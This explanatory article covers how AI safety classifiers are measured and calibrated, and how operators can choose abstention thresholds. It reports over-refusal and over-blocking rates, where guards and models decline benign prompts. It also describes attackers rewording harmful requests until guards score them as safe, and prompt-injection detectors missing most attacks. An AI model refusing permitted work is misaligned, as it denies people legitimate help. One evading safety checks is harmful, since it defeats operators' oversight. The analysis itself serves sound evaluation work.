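# Calibrated Abstention in AI Safety Classifiers: Uncertainty, Over-Blocking and Missed Attacks

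## What safety classifiers do and the two errors they make

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a model used only to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Companies that build products on large language models run it alongside the main model, which does the actual work, and use its verdict to allow or block each message. A typical policy covers topics such as weapons, malware, fraud, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or over-blocking, occurs when it flags or blocks benign content. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it lets harmful content through.

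Many requests fall close to the line between safe and unsafe, where informed people would disagree about the right label, and a bare "safe" or "unsafe" does not show that doubt. A classifier can instead abstain on such inputs, giving no verdict, and the system then passes the decision on, for example to a stronger classifier or a person. For this to work, the classifier's stated confidence has to match how often it is right, which statisticians call calibration. Abstention and calibration both help manage the two errors, which are harder to measure than they look.

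### Where the classifier sits

An input guard checks the prompt before it reaches the main model. An output guard checks the finished response before it reaches the user. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by a company that tests AI models, explains why some products use both. An input guard can stop jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) early, which also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, such as an inappropriate picture generated from a benign prompt. However, it can delay the response, because the system may have to hold text back until the guard has checked it.

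A streaming guard avoids much of that wait by scoring each token (a word or part of a word) as the main model writes it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one. This guard is a language model with a small added classification layer that labels each new token, so the system can cut a response off partway. The team found it only modestly less accurate than its sister model, which judges complete text.

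One guard can also check both the user's input and the model's response. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety takes a prompt, an optional image and an optional response, and returns one label for the user's input and another for the response. On request, it also lists the categories of harm.

Developers also train main models to decline some requests themselves. When a main model declines a benign request, this is usually called over-refusal. To a user it can look just like a classifier's block, but the remedy is different. An operator can adjust or replace a classifier without changing the main model, whereas a tendency to refuse is in the main model's weights. Published refusal rates sometimes mix the two. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, for which the company ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers but tested proprietary models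 through their developers' endpoints, where a refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it.

### From language model to classifier

Most current guard models are themselves language models. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To turn it into a classifier, a developer gives it a written policy, the text to judge, and an instruction to answer with one of two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The score then comes from the probabilities of those two words at the place where the answer goes:

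score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

The system flags the text when the score is above a threshold. At 0.5, this means choosing the more probable word. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used 0.5 for every guard they compared, partly because operators often do not know the ratio of harmful to benign traffic, which they would need to tune the threshold. The procedure does not guarantee that a text scoring 0.9 has a 90% chance of being harmful.

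Guards differ in where the policy comes from. Models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are trained on their developers' definitions of harm. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that applies whatever policy the operator supplies. The guide recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy (1) and what does not (0), and a handful of short examples near the boundary. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best. The operator can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. But according to the guide, a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on its own task and cost less to run. OpenAI first runs small classifiers tuned to miss little, then sends only the content they flag to the reasoning model.

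Squeezing the whole judgment into one label word has a known weakness. Lek and colleagues fed prompts to several guards a piece at a time and tracked the score. It often leapt to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", and moving the phrase elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, turns the question around. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and flags the text when the "unsafe" assumption explains it better:

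score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe), with a flag when the result is above zero

Either way the outcome is a number and a cut-off, and the same bookkeeping applies.

### Counting the errors

Each judgment ends in one of four outcomes.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Benign content | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

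Researchers condense these counts into a few standard measures, and every one of them leaves something out.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful content caught | All benign content: flagging everything gives 100% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign content flagged | All misses: flagging nothing gives 0% |
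| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of benign content passed, or 1 minus the false positive rate | All misses, again |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flags that are right | Misses, and the fact that it shifts with the mix of traffic |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | a single figure for both, low if either is low | Which error is the larger, and all true negatives |

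When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier flags can be benign, even if its error rates are low. Suppose a service handles a million requests and 1,000 of them are harmful, a base rate (the harmful share of all traffic) of 0.1%. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the benign ones. It therefore catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign requests. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, so precision (the share of flags that are correct) is under 9%.

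On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the same classifier at the same threshold makes 950 correct flags and 10 false ones. Its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.97, compared with an F1 of 0.16 on the live traffic. Accuracy is also misleading, because the classifier is right on 99.0% of the million requests, while a program that allowed every request would be right on 99.9%. For half of the flags to be correct at the live traffic's base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% with recall still at 95%.

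Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful content than that. ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, is one of the more realistic, and roughly 7% of its test prompts are toxic. The hypothetical classifier would have a precision of about 88% on it. A published precision or F1 figure is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on a service with a different base rate.

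Recall and the false positive rate depend on which harmful and benign content is tested, though not on the base rate in this way. NVIDIA ran its Nemotron guard on three sets of ordinary questions about images, documents and diagrams, and assumed they were all safe. The guard wrongly flagged 2.3% of one set, 5.8% of another and 0.1% of the third. On the million requests above, the lowest and highest of these rates would produce about 1,000 and 58,000 false flags.

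### Moving the threshold

An operator who finds the false flags intolerable can raise the threshold, but the same classifier may then miss more harmful content. If the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, content that scores between those values is no longer flagged, whether it is harmful or benign. Recall and the false positive rate can therefore only fall or stay the same. Lowering the threshold has the reverse effect. Improving both rates at once requires a classifier whose scores separate harmful from benign content more cleanly.

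*ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in finance, medicine and law, reports results for a guard called Aegis-Guard-D at two thresholds. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts, the guard caught 43.5% of the harmful ones. At 5%, it caught 75.4%. If those rates held on the million requests, the 5% setting would catch 754 harmful requests instead of 435, but false flags would rise from 9,990 to 49,950. The 1% setting produces about 23 false flags per catch, while each of the additional 319 catches at the 5% setting adds about 125. The choice of threshold depends on how much each error harms the people involved, which error rates don't measure.

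Some guards offer a cruder version of the same control. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The operator chooses whether to count this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested both modes on the 4-billion-parameter version. Counting controversial content as unsafe raised recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and cut precision from 89.1% to 68.8%. Training has a similar effect before any threshold is applied. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in its training data, the resulting model passed some borderline items that had previously been flagged.

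### Similar F1, different errors

The Artificial Analysis comparison of guard models uses average F1 as its headline metric. The company tested specialist guards, moderation services and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest (a mix of synthetic and human-written prompts) and 450 from XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts containing words usually found in unsafe ones. It weighted the three sets equally so that ToxicChat would not dominate the average. It also plotted recall against specificity, because F1 does not show which kind of error a model makes. The models ranged from permissive to restrictive, with the more restrictive ones catching more harm but blocking more benign prompts. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best and that the choice depends on the product. NVIDIA partnered on the work and has several models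 in the comparison, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

Harsh and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 samples. The two models with the highest F1 scores were almost level, Nemotron Safety at 0.761 and Qwen's guard at 0.756. Qwen's guard missed fewer unsafe samples, about 7,000 against Nemotron's 9,900, but Nemotron wrongly flagged far fewer safe ones, about 11,200 against 16,500 based on the precision figures. In the paper's confusion matrices, Nemotron's count is closer to 14,000, which narrows the gap but does not reverse it. The false positive counts need some caution because all the safe samples come from one dataset and were labelled using an automatic toxicity score with a cutoff of 0.5. Part of the measured error is therefore disagreement between two classifiers.

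The test set also shows that a middling F1 score can mean little. Since 54.7% of the samples are unsafe, a program that flagged every sample would score 0.71, ahead of eight of the 14 models. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall instead, because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, but the same program would come first in that ranking. Precision alone is misleading too, because it doesn't count misses. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had the second-highest precision in the test, 81%, but missed three quarters of the unsafe content.

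The differences are wider on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Lek and colleagues measured an average F1 of 84.8 out of 100 for WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and 84.9 for their own LLaDA-Guard. On PHTest, a set of benign prompts like "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% and LLaDA-Guard 12%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but its average F1 was 78. The ranking deserves some caution because Lek and colleagues were testing their own model, but the spread among its rivals does not depend on LLaDA-Guard's result.

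The same thing can happen with a single model. On the seven English prompt benchmarks in the Qwen3Guard report, the largest model averages an F1 of 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, even though the two modes treat every controversial prompt in opposite ways. The averages nearly match because the benchmarks use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. Strict mode is 15 points ahead on Aegis and 14 points behind on ToxicChat. The report's headline average of 90.0 for this model comes from picking the better mode for each benchmark, which requires labels that an operator does not have for live traffic.

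## Calibration: when a score can be read as a probability

F1 and the error rates depend only on which side of the threshold each score falls, but abstention also requires distinguishing a near-certain "unsafe" from a marginal one. An operator can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, and only for traffic like the data used to check its calibration.

### Definition and measurement

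A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. A score of 0.9 is an "unsafe" verdict with 90% confidence, and a score of 0.2 is a "safe" verdict with 80% confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence p, a share p of its verdicts are correct:

P(verdict is correct | confidence = p) = p

A stricter version applies to the score itself: 90% of the inputs that score 0.9 are harmful, and 20% of those that score 0.2.

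No test set has enough inputs at exactly 0.9 to check this directly. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. The table works this out for 1,000 made-up predictions.

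| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.0090 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.0240 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.0660 |

The last column adds up to 0.103, so the ECE is 10.3%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the ECE equals average confidence (89.3%) minus overall accuracy (79.0%).

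ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so either could produce the same 10.3%. Because ECE is an average, a large group of easy inputs can hide a small group whose scores are badly wrong. In small samples, chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, which inflates ECE.

### Ranking is a separate ability

Suppose a classifier gives every harmful prompt a score of 0.40 and every benign prompt 0.30. Its ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.35 would produce no errors. But the scores are wrong as probabilities, since every prompt that scores 0.40 is harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, a program that gives every prompt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

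Real guards show a milder form of this split between ranking and calibration. Lek and colleagues measured ranking with a summary of precision and recall across all thresholds. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first of 13 guards on that measure but eighth on ECE, at 13.8%. Llama Guard 3 came ninth on ranking but second on ECE, at 9.5%.

An operator who can set a threshold using labelled examples from the service's own traffic mainly needs scores that rank harmful content above harmless content. Calibration matters when the operator reads a score as the probability of harm, compares scores from different guards, or sends everything scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer.

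### Measurements of guard models

In an early audit, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. ECE varied widely by dataset. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of plainly harmful prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Several guards, including WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

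On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so its scores were unreliable as probabilities. Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, which is less dangerous than overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. Under the paper's formula for ECE, the rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

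Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In the 2026 comparison by Lek and colleagues, average ECE across seven datasets ranged from 8.75% for their own LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small Granite Guardian model. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3, at 12.7%. WildGuard's 10.9% is lower than its ECE in the earlier audit, but the datasets differ.

Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict have a different problem, because their scores can be almost all zero or one. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found this for 99.8% of the scores from one such guard for text and images. When the false positive rate was held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) traced how such scores arise by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe". Even on benign inputs that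 the model wrongly flagged, this probability rose towards certainty as the reasoning went on. Na's own guard, which computes a score in one pass without written reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%.

### The Safety-Flag benchmark

Most of these studies covered only specialist guards. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and guards on the same benchmark. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven existing datasets, half of them harmful, and reduces every label to "flag" or "do not flag". Each general-purpose model chose between two lettered options, and Hu calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.

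The table gives the results for the six main models. The last two columns show the error rate on all items and the error rate when the model abstains on the half where it is least confident.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
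| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, while OLMo-2-7B let more than half of the harmful items through. Each model's ECE was much lower on the class it leaned towards. Llama's was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, while OLMo's was 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones. OLMo's overall ECE is nearly the lowest in the table, so an operator who chose by calibration alone could pick the model that misses the most harmful items.

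Abstaining on the least confident half lowered every model's error rate more than abstaining at random would have. How much it helped depended on how many of the errors were among the low-confidence items, which ECE does not measure. OLMo improved least despite its low ECE. The error rate of Na's guard, tested the same way on other data, fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but they were worse at identifying errors. A system that abstains on the least confident cases would therefore do better with token probabilities when they are available.

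The four specialist guards flagged between 4% and 19% of benign items, against an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. Their ECE was also lower, at 8% to 18% against an average of 20.5%. Their miss rates varied far more, from 11% for WildGuard to 50% for ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis, the two best calibrated, were trained on data that overlaps with part of the test. Without the overlapping datasets, the guards' average ECE was 13%, still below that of the general-purpose models.

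The pattern is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The six general-purpose models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and one of the seven datasets tests everyday moral judgment, which few safety policies cover. The results also depend on the wording of the question. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of benign items OLMo flagged in the moral-judgment set rose from 3% to 73%. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the model and prompt used to measure it, and an operator who edits the prompt has to measure again.

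### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, a method from 2017, corrects overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of every score, log(score / (1 − score)), by the same factor. The log-odds are the difference between the model's raw values for the two label words.

1. Collect labelled examples that the guard did not see in training, and record the log-odds for each.
2. Divide the log-odds by a number T, the temperature, and convert the results back into probabilities.
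3. Keep the value of T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall. Confident errors count heavily against a value.
4. Use the same T for all later inputs.

With T = 3, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.91, 0.99 becomes 0.82, and 0.6 becomes 0.53. A score of 0.5 does not change.

Hu fitted a temperature for each of the six general-purpose models on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell to between a third and a sixth of its former level. Five models ended with an ECE between 3.5% and 5.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the temperature of 9.0, still had an ECE of 11.8%. Its errors were almost all false alarms, and a temperature can pull scores towards 0.5 but cannot shift them all down.

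These gains rely on labelled data from the same source as the test data. Liu and colleagues also fitted temperatures on one small dataset and applied them to the others, which is closer to what an operator without labelled traffic could do. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, Llama Guard 3's did not change, and MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better.

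Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. A harmful prompt that scores 0.02 will still pass, with a slightly higher score. An operator who uses another threshold, such as 0.9, has to choose a new one after scaling, because fewer inputs will reach 0.9.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration, from 2021, needs no labelled data. It tries to remove a guard's built-in lean towards one of the label words.

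1. Give the guard its usual instructions with an empty message, such as a single space, and record the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".
2. For each real input, divide the probability of each label by its probability for the empty message.
3. Rescale the two results so that they add up to one.

Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard gave a lone space a 75.5% probability of being safe. Correcting for this lean toward "safe" raises a prompt's unsafe score from 0.40 to 0.67, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. The correction adds a constant to the log-odds, whereas temperature scaling divides them by a constant. It can therefore correct a lean toward one verdict, but it also changes the balance between misses and false positives.

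An empty message really is safe, so the method is wrong to treat a guard's answer to it as pure bias. WildGuard gave the empty message a 99.5% probability of being safe, and dividing by its answer means that any prompt with an unsafe score above 0.005 is labelled unsafe. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. The method improved calibration for the other five guards tested on prompts, mostly by small amounts, but worsened it for seven of nine on responses.

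Both methods apply one correction to every input, so they cannot help a guard that is overconfident about medical questions and underconfident about fraud. They also need token probabilities, which some commercial services hide. For that reason, Hu could not compute an ECE from token probabilities for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini.

Some developers work on calibration during training instead. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be more robust to rewording and cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one dataset, although the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%. *UniGuard* (2026) added a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. The resulting guard could decide more cases by itself at a preset confidence threshold, including in settings it had not been trained on.

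### The base rate changes what a score means

Even perfect calibration on a test set does not carry over to traffic with a different share of harmful content. Suppose a guard is calibrated on data that is half harmful, as Safety-Flag's is. Of the inputs that score 0.9, nine are harmful for every benign one. Since the two classes are equally common in the test, a score of 0.9 must be nine times as frequent among harmful inputs as among benign ones. That ratio is the evidence the score provides, and Bayes' rule combines it with the base rate π of the live traffic:

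odds of harm = score / (1 − score) × π / (1 − π)

If 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, there is one harmful request for every 999 benign ones. The odds of harm are then 9 × 1/999, or 9 to 999, so the probability of harm is 9/1,008, about 0.9%. The same effect pushed precision under 9% in the earlier example of a million requests.

| Score, calibrated on half-harmful data | Probability of harm if 10% of traffic is harmful | If 1% is harmful | If 0.1% is harmful |
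|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a prompt needs a score of 0.999 before it is as likely to be harmful as not. Scores that high are also where guards are least reliable, since so many of their predictions crowd together near certainty. (Weighting harmful examples more heavily in training shifts scores too, and calls for a similar correction.)

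The correction is easy for LLaDA-Guard because its raw score is already the logarithm of the ratio. Lek and colleagues turn the score into a probability by assuming that harmful and benign inputs are equally common. An operator with a better estimate of the harmful share, π, can first add log(π / (1 − π)) to the score, which is −6.9 at a base rate of 0.1%. Estimating π takes work because, at that rate, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful ones.

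The formula also assumes that harmful and benign inputs in live traffic each resemble their counterparts in the test set. Many test sets contain benign prompts chosen because they sound alarming, while much real traffic is plainly harmless. A score of 0.9 would then be rarer among real benign requests than the test suggests, and the true probability of harm would be higher than 0.9%. The error can also be in the other direction. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated benign prompts may produce a very different false positive rate on real users' messages. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested separate models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is right, and the best still had an average ECE of 20.6% on 13 datasets kept out of training. The formula gives a first estimate, which the operator has to check against labelled live traffic.

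### Scores under attack

A guard is calibrated when its scores match the average rate of harm among ordinary prompts. For example, it is calibrated at 0.01 if one in a hundred ordinary prompts with that score is harmful. An attacker can reword a harmful request until it scores 0.01, but the request is still harmful, so the score is not its probability of harm. Recalibrating on past traffic cannot fix this, because the probability that a prompt with a given score is harmful depends on who sent it.

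Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the calibration of detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page for a model to follow. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts and kept it fixed as the inputs changed. On documents with hidden scams or misinformation, one of Meta's Prompt-Guard detectors had an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.2%, which suggests good calibration. On the attacks alone, its ECE was 90.7%, meaning that it gave the average attack only about a 9% probability of being an attack.

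The overall ECE could hardly have revealed this, because the test contained only 60 attacks among 838 documents. Even scoring every attack zero would have added at most 7.2 points, or at most 0.1 points in traffic where 0.1% of documents are attacks. The attack-only figure doesn't isolate poor calibration either, since a perfectly calibrated detector would also do badly on it if attacks were indistinguishable from benign text. It does show how little an operator can rely on a low score, whatever the cause.

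Biswas also reports that the detectors assigned missed attacks an average benign probability of 99% or higher. This is largely because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that scored below them necessarily had a benign probability above 97%.

An operator can correct a detector by adjusting its temperature or threshold only if its scores still tend to rank attacks above benign documents. Biswas also used a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. On injections that hijack the model's task without any harmful wording, it missed 80.5% of attacks, yet a random attack still scored above a random benign document 91% of the time. It was flagging only 0.1% of benign documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with a modest increase in false positives. With ProtectAI's detector, the attack scored higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance,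 so adjusting the temperature or threshold would not fix it.

Under attack, guard models may be better calibrated when they judge responses than when they judge prompts. On the jailbreak set that Liu and colleagues used, WildGuard's ECE was 34.9% on prompts and 13.1% on the models' responses. The other guards that could judge both also had a lower ECE on responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack distorts the prompt more than the response. Temperature scaling only reduced WildGuard's ECE on prompts to 34.3%. Contextual calibration reduced it to 26.2% by pushing scores towards "unsafe", which helped because the set was made up of attacks, but the same push made WildGuard's scores worse on ordinary prompts.

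## What makes an input ambiguous

A score near 0.5 shows an operator that a guard is unsure but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. The guard may have misread a request that any person would find clear, or the request may be ambiguous, meaning that informed judges with the same information as the guard could not settle on a label either.

### Four sources of doubt

Sometimes an input is ambiguous because the guard lacks context about who is asking and why. Someone who has forgotten their own password and a thief could both ask, "How do I get past the password on this laptop?" Nobody could tell from the prompt alone which of them is asking, though proof of ownership would settle it.

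Dual use means that the same help serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose a teacher asks for a lesson on how phishing emails fool people. The lesson would help pupils recognise the tricks, but it could also help someone write such an email. Checking that the teacher is genuine doesn't remove the doubt about everyone else who later reads the lesson. Whoever writes the policy still has to weigh the benefit against the risk.

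An input can be ambiguous because the policy is vague or contested. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether it covers quoting such language for teaching. Under that ban, it is unclear whether a history student's request for the wording of an old propaganda poster is allowed, even though the student's purpose is plain.

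Finally, the guard may not have learned to classify an input that people find clear. Programmers know that "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program. A guard whose training data contains "kill" mostly in violent prompts may still give it a score of 0.5.

| Source of doubt | Would more training remove it? | Would more context? | Would a clearer policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | No | Yes | Only by deciding without the context |
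| Dual use | No | Partly | Yes, by fixing which risks to accept |
| Vague or contested policy | No | Rarely | Yes for the label, though people may still dispute the rule |
| Case the guard has not learned | Yes | Sometimes | No |

### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

Statisticians separate aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data a model is trained on, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The doubt about the Python question is epistemic, while the doubt about the laptop is aleatoric for a guard that receives only the prompt. If 5% of the people who send that prompt are thieves, the best possible score is 0.05, and more training only makes the estimate more precise. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the information available, since much of the doubt would disappear if the guard also received proof of ownership. A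 vague policy fits neither term well, because there is no correct label to learn until someone writes the rule.

Penetration testing is a harder case. A tester simulates an attack on a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Suppose a user asks a model to break into a company's server and offers no proof of permission. More training cannot supply that proof. The user can claim to be authorised, but so can a criminal, so the claim is weak evidence. Even if the permission is real, the attack code would work just as well for anyone who later obtained it. The request therefore combines missing context with dual use.

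Whether an input is ambiguous also depends on what the label means. Nobody can tell from a request for help with penetration testing whether the user is an attacker, but it may be easy to tell whether the policy allows the request, since an operator can ban all penetration testing. Under such a ban, a guard that gives the request a 0.99 probability of violating the policy is right, even if most of the people asking are honest. A score calibrated for one of these questions therefore can't be read as a probability for the other.

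A classifier can also be unsure about a prompt that isn't ambiguous. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and selected prompts from the rest that the ensemble scored between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial, for example harmful requests disguised as fiction. Human annotators relabelled the selected prompts and wrote a sentence about what each user wanted. Their sentences were more similar to each other than to those written by Llama-3.1-8B. Guards trained on the human sentences had the highest average F1 in the study across five outside benchmarks. Some of the original doubt was therefore probably epistemic, although the annotators also disagreed with each other on some of the prompts.

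### Disagreement among annotators

The usual way to measure ambiguity is to have several people label the same item. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who answer "safe" almost every time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of items. Kappa is 0.90 if each marks half of the items as harmful, but 0.47 if each marks only 5% as harmful. Kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful content are therefore hard to compare.

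On the prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected, kappa was 0.55, which corresponds to about 78% agreement if the labels are evenly split. The annotators used a four-point scale with two "uncertain" labels in the middle, and most disagreements were between neighbouring points. Their labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72% of the prompts, so a guard that reproduced the new labels perfectly would be 72% accurate against the old ones.

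These prompts were unusually hard. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people rated how harmful models' outputs were, and their agreement was about 0.80 by Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two raters.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). A language model had written the prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, and the selection favoured the middle levels. People disagreed most about prompts at levels from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. One such prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

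Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. A rater's earlier answers were more useful than their traits for predicting their ratings. Given a person's ratings of 100 other prompts, GPT-4.1 made predictions that were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when given the group's average ratings. This suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since random answers can't be predicted, although some of the improvement may come from people using different parts of the scale.

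Careless labelling can look like ambiguity. Oesterling and colleagues identify three causes of disagreement among annotators: mistakes in doing the task, vague policies and differences in values. To tell these apart, they fitted a few readable rules to each annotator's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. They applied this method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations.

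- Some annotators flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. They had judged the whole conversation instead of the reply, a mistake that clearer instructions could prevent.
- Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing. The policy did not make clear whether that was enough.
- When a chatbot responded to a flat-earth believer by kindly changing the subject, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters more often accepted it. A developer would have to decide whose judgment to follow.

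A simple count of disagreements would mix all three, and a majority vote would hide them.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found similar mistakes in 91 conversations where most human annotators disagreed with at least two of three language models about the user's intent. Annotators picked one category when several applied, or flagged alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the written definition. It proposes having language models label from detailed definitions instead, because a model can reread the current text for every item. However, comparing humans with models cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

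Careless annotation can also hide ambiguity. In *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators corrected labels that a language model had drafted, which raised their speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. If two annotators accept the same draft label for a borderline item without checking it, they will appear to agree.

### Disagreement among models and policies

Comparing models' labels is cheaper than paying annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label part of BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and responses, and found that each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used three guards to judge responses. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

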